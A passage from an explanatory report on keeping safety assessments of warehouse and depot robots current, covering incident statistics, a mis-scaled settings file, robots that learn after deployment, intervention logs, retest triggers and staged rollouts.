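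The full bin may be a case of distribution shift caused by the passage of time. A bin fills up over a day, so a short test that starts with an empty one never reaches that state. However, the account doesn't describe what the robot was trained on, and shelf-stocking may simply have been too hard for the other robot on any day. Leaving the building was a separate failure, because it is a poor fallback even if the robot couldn't have avoided getting stuck.

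AGIBOT (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate over 64,828 tasks in a six-day trial on a tablet production line in June, which implies roughly six failures. The factory robots completed about a thousand tasks per hour of operation, compared with about 70 for the shop robots combined, so a factory "task" must have been a brief, repeated step. A buyer can't use the factory figure to predict how a robot will perform in a shop, or in a depot whose layout changes.

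BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, describes managers who repeatedly overruled Amazon's warehouse staffing software by adding hours it had not recommended. They said the software did not account for context, such as how urgent the work was in one area or what individual employees were good at. Amazon replied that these accounts reflect the experience of a few managers, and it plans tighter limits on overrides.

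If the managers are right, the system lacked information it needed, so the same inputs could call for different staffing on different days. This is a gap in the inputs, like the cartons of wine that look the same as cartons of jumpers, and doesn't necessarily mean that the warehouse has changed since Amazon built the system. The managers may also have been protecting their own areas from having too few people. Amazon could find out by recording the reason for each override and comparing results on similar shifts with and without overrides. Such a system also affects a depot robot if it sends extra temporary staff to the robot's aisle.

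### What incident counts leave out

Official incident counts rarely show how risky a machine is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California's crash dashboard listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 as of 19 November, and that Waymo cars were in 536 (94%) of them. Without each company's mileage, these counts don't show whether Waymo's cars crash more often per mile than others or just drive more.

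A crash count exaggerates the danger if it treats minor crashes like serious ones. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo has reported to the federal regulator, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Crash counts also leave out closed-lane entries that didn't lead to a crash, although these were the reason for the ban.

Comparing injury counts from warehouse robots requires knowing how many trips the robots made. Suppose one depot records two injuries in a year and another records four. If the second depot's robots made ten times as many trips, its injury rate per trip was a fifth of the first depot's. The rate alone wouldn't show whether the injuries happened in conditions the supplier had tested, or whether staff at the first depot report minor knocks more carefully.

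ITPro reports that DHL passed 500 million warehouse picks with mobile robots from Locus Robotics at 35 sites. This count of completed picks shows a lot of use, but an assessor would also need the number of failures and the conditions at each site.

### The same weights with different settings

An assessment can go out of date while the site and the model stay exactly the same. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, shows how. Many policies output numbers on a standard scale, and a settings file converts them into physical movements. For each direction of movement, the file holds a low value and a high value taken from the training data. The conversion is

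movement = low + z × (high − low)

where z is the policy's output. Suppose the policy outputs 0.5 for a sideways movement and the correct file has a low of −2 cm and a high of 4 cm. The gripper moves 1 cm. If an engineer loads the file from a related dataset, with a high of 8 cm, the same output moves it 3 cm. After five such commands, the gripper is 10 cm from where it should be.

Tai tested this in simulation by replaying recorded demonstrations. On one group of tasks, all 28 replays succeeded with the correct settings, but only two did with settings from a related dataset. On another group, the same change cut successes from 26 of 26 to none. When Tai blended the wrong settings into the correct ones in steps, successes went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and 2, so even a partly wrong file caused many failures.

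A replay sends fixed movements and can't react to what the cameras see. A working policy might correct some of the error or drift further into unfamiliar situations, so the size of the effect on a real robot is uncertain. The check takes little effort, because engineers can compare the two files and calculate the difference in movement without running the robot. A wrong scale is also one possible reason why the seven policies that Kim tested never succeeded.

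Tai argues that the settings are part of the policy, because they determine what the robot does. For an assessor, this view is more useful than treating the problem as an ordinary configuration error, because a certificate that names only the model's weights would still appear to apply after someone changed the settings, the control rate or the gripper convention. The depot should record all four together and check them each time the robot starts.

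### Robots that learn on the job

A robot that learns from its own work changes without anyone installing an update. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ROBO-COP, a system in which a language model directs the robot by choosing between scripted movements and a vision-language-action (VLA) model. ROBO-COP splits each attempt into skills and keeps the successful ones as training data, even if the whole attempt failed. When it has enough data, it trains a candidate policy and tries it out during normal work, with the old policy as a fallback.

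The candidate replaces the old policy only if the skills it trained for meet expectations. Its task success rate and its completion rate for skills from earlier updates must also stay within a set margin of the old policy's.

After 100 deployment attempts at each of ten simulated tasks, ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8% of new test attempts, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a fixed policy. A version that retrained every 30 attempts and installed each new policy without checking it reached 65.8%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on choosing when to train and rejecting bad updates. On three real tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%.

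These checks don't show whether an update is safe, because they measure only whether the robot finishes tasks and skills. A policy that works faster but knocks over more cartons could pass. The margins are also relative to the policy in use at the time, so if each update could lose 2 points on an older skill, ten updates could lose 20 without breaking the rule. A depot should compare every candidate with the version it originally approved, and count drops and collisions separately.

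ROBO-COP also has to revise its own notes after an update. If the old policy often dropped red blocks, the notes may advise against using it for red blocks, and the system would never try the new policy on them, even if it can do the job. Depot staff may likewise keep soft sacks away from the robot for months after a supplier has fixed the problem, or trust it with sacks that a new version handles worse.

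Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, leave the main model unchanged and let the robot add to a separate memory. When an attempt succeeds in a situation slightly outside what the robot has learned, the robot stores the skill without asking an operator. Action success on a stream of varied cases rose from 74.0% to 87.9%. In simulation, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points as the robot learned later ones, compared with 11.4 points for a common fine-tuning method. Most of the team works for Skylark Labs, which developed the system.

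The method covers only cases close to known skills and leaves out learning from failures. An average loss of 0.5 points could also hide a larger loss on a single skill. If a robot has 20 skills, a 10-point loss on one and none on the others gives that average.

Because the main model never changes, a check of its weights would show the same version in December as in June, even though the robot now behaves differently. The recorded version therefore has to include the memory. The robot also needs a reliable judge of success. If the judge accepts a placement that crushed the box, the robot may store the movement and repeat it. ROBO-COP uses two judges, one that reads the program's output and another that watches video. In one case, the video judge rejected a grasp that the other had accepted.

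### Logging what staff have to fix

To keep its assessment current, the depot first needs a record of how the robot performs. Neely suggests asking a vendor how often the robot stops, what it does when it stops and who notices. The depot should log the same things for its own robot, along with the conditions, the software version and any contact. It also has to log uneventful jobs so that it can calculate rates.

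| Parcels touching the target | Grasps | Times staff stepped in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Three or more | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| All | 4,300 | 64 | 1.5% |

In this invented log, crowded cages cause most of the small rise in the overall rate from 1% to 1.5%. The depot's operating limits allow at most two parcels to touch the target, so the 300 grasps also show that the depth-camera check is letting through some cages that exceed this limit. Staff should compare the log with the permitted conditions every week. They should also compare those conditions with plans for the coming months, because a staffing plan or a racking order can reveal a change before the robot encounters it.

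Intervention rates depend on people as well as the robot. A nervous new shift leader may step in twice as often, while one who trusts the robot may wait too long. Recording a reason for each intervention helps separate these cases.

### Triggers for stopping and retesting

The depot should decide in advance what will make it stop using the agent or retest it, because a busy manager in December has strong reasons to wait another week.

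| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Contact with a person, or a carton falls where someone could stand | Stop every robot with that software, at every site, until engineers know the cause |
| Staff step in on nine or more of a week's 200 soft sacks | Leave sacks to staff until new trials are complete |
| Cages more crowded than any in the trials | Thin out the cages, or test at the new level |
| Moved racking or a changed floor surface | Repeat the stopping and route tests there before the next shift |

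The threshold of nine is based on staff normally stepping in on 2% of sacks, or four times in an average week. At that rate, nine or more interventions would happen by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the trigger would go off in about 40% of weeks, so the depot would have roughly a one-in-three chance of missing the change for two weeks. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but cause more unnecessary tests.

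### Staged rollouts and updates

A company with several depots should introduce the robot, or a new version of it, at one site before the others. The early sites should differ from each other. If ten similar depots had no serious problem, up to 26% of depots like them could still have one, at 95% confidence, and the company would learn little about a depot with narrower aisles. A staged rollout in June would also miss a fault that appears only in December, so the company should repeat the early stages at the start of the peak season, with staff watching.

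The trials that an update needs depend on what it changes:

| Change | Check before normal work resumes |
|---|---|
| Settings that convert outputs into movements | Compare with the approved file, then replay recorded movements with an empty gripper; run grasp trials if anything differs |
| Retrained arm policy | Trials across all permitted conditions, since retraining can make some of them worse |
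| Rules about which hazard takes priority | Staged situations in which two hazards conflict |
| Newly stored skills | Install them in batches, and repeat the trials of older skills |
| Driving speed | Stopping distance with heavy loads, and every blind corner |
| Reports or screens for staff | No trials, if a comparison of files shows that the control software is unchanged |

A full retest of 300 grasps takes 50 hours if each grasp takes ten minutes to prepare, so retesting after monthly updates would take 600 hours a year. Combining updates reduces testing time but leaves known faults in place for longer. In the meantime, the depot can keep the robot out of the conditions where the fault appears. It should test that restriction too, because Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the company had narrowed their operating limits.

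A repair needs its own evidence that it worked. Suppose the robot clips the racking on 2% of passes around one corner and the supplier sends a fix. Fifty clean passes in a row would be weak evidence for the fix, since an unrepaired robot would manage them 36% of the time. The depot would need 149 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. It should vary the load, speed and approach over those passes, because a fix that works for one arrangement of the corner may fail when somebody leaves a cage there.
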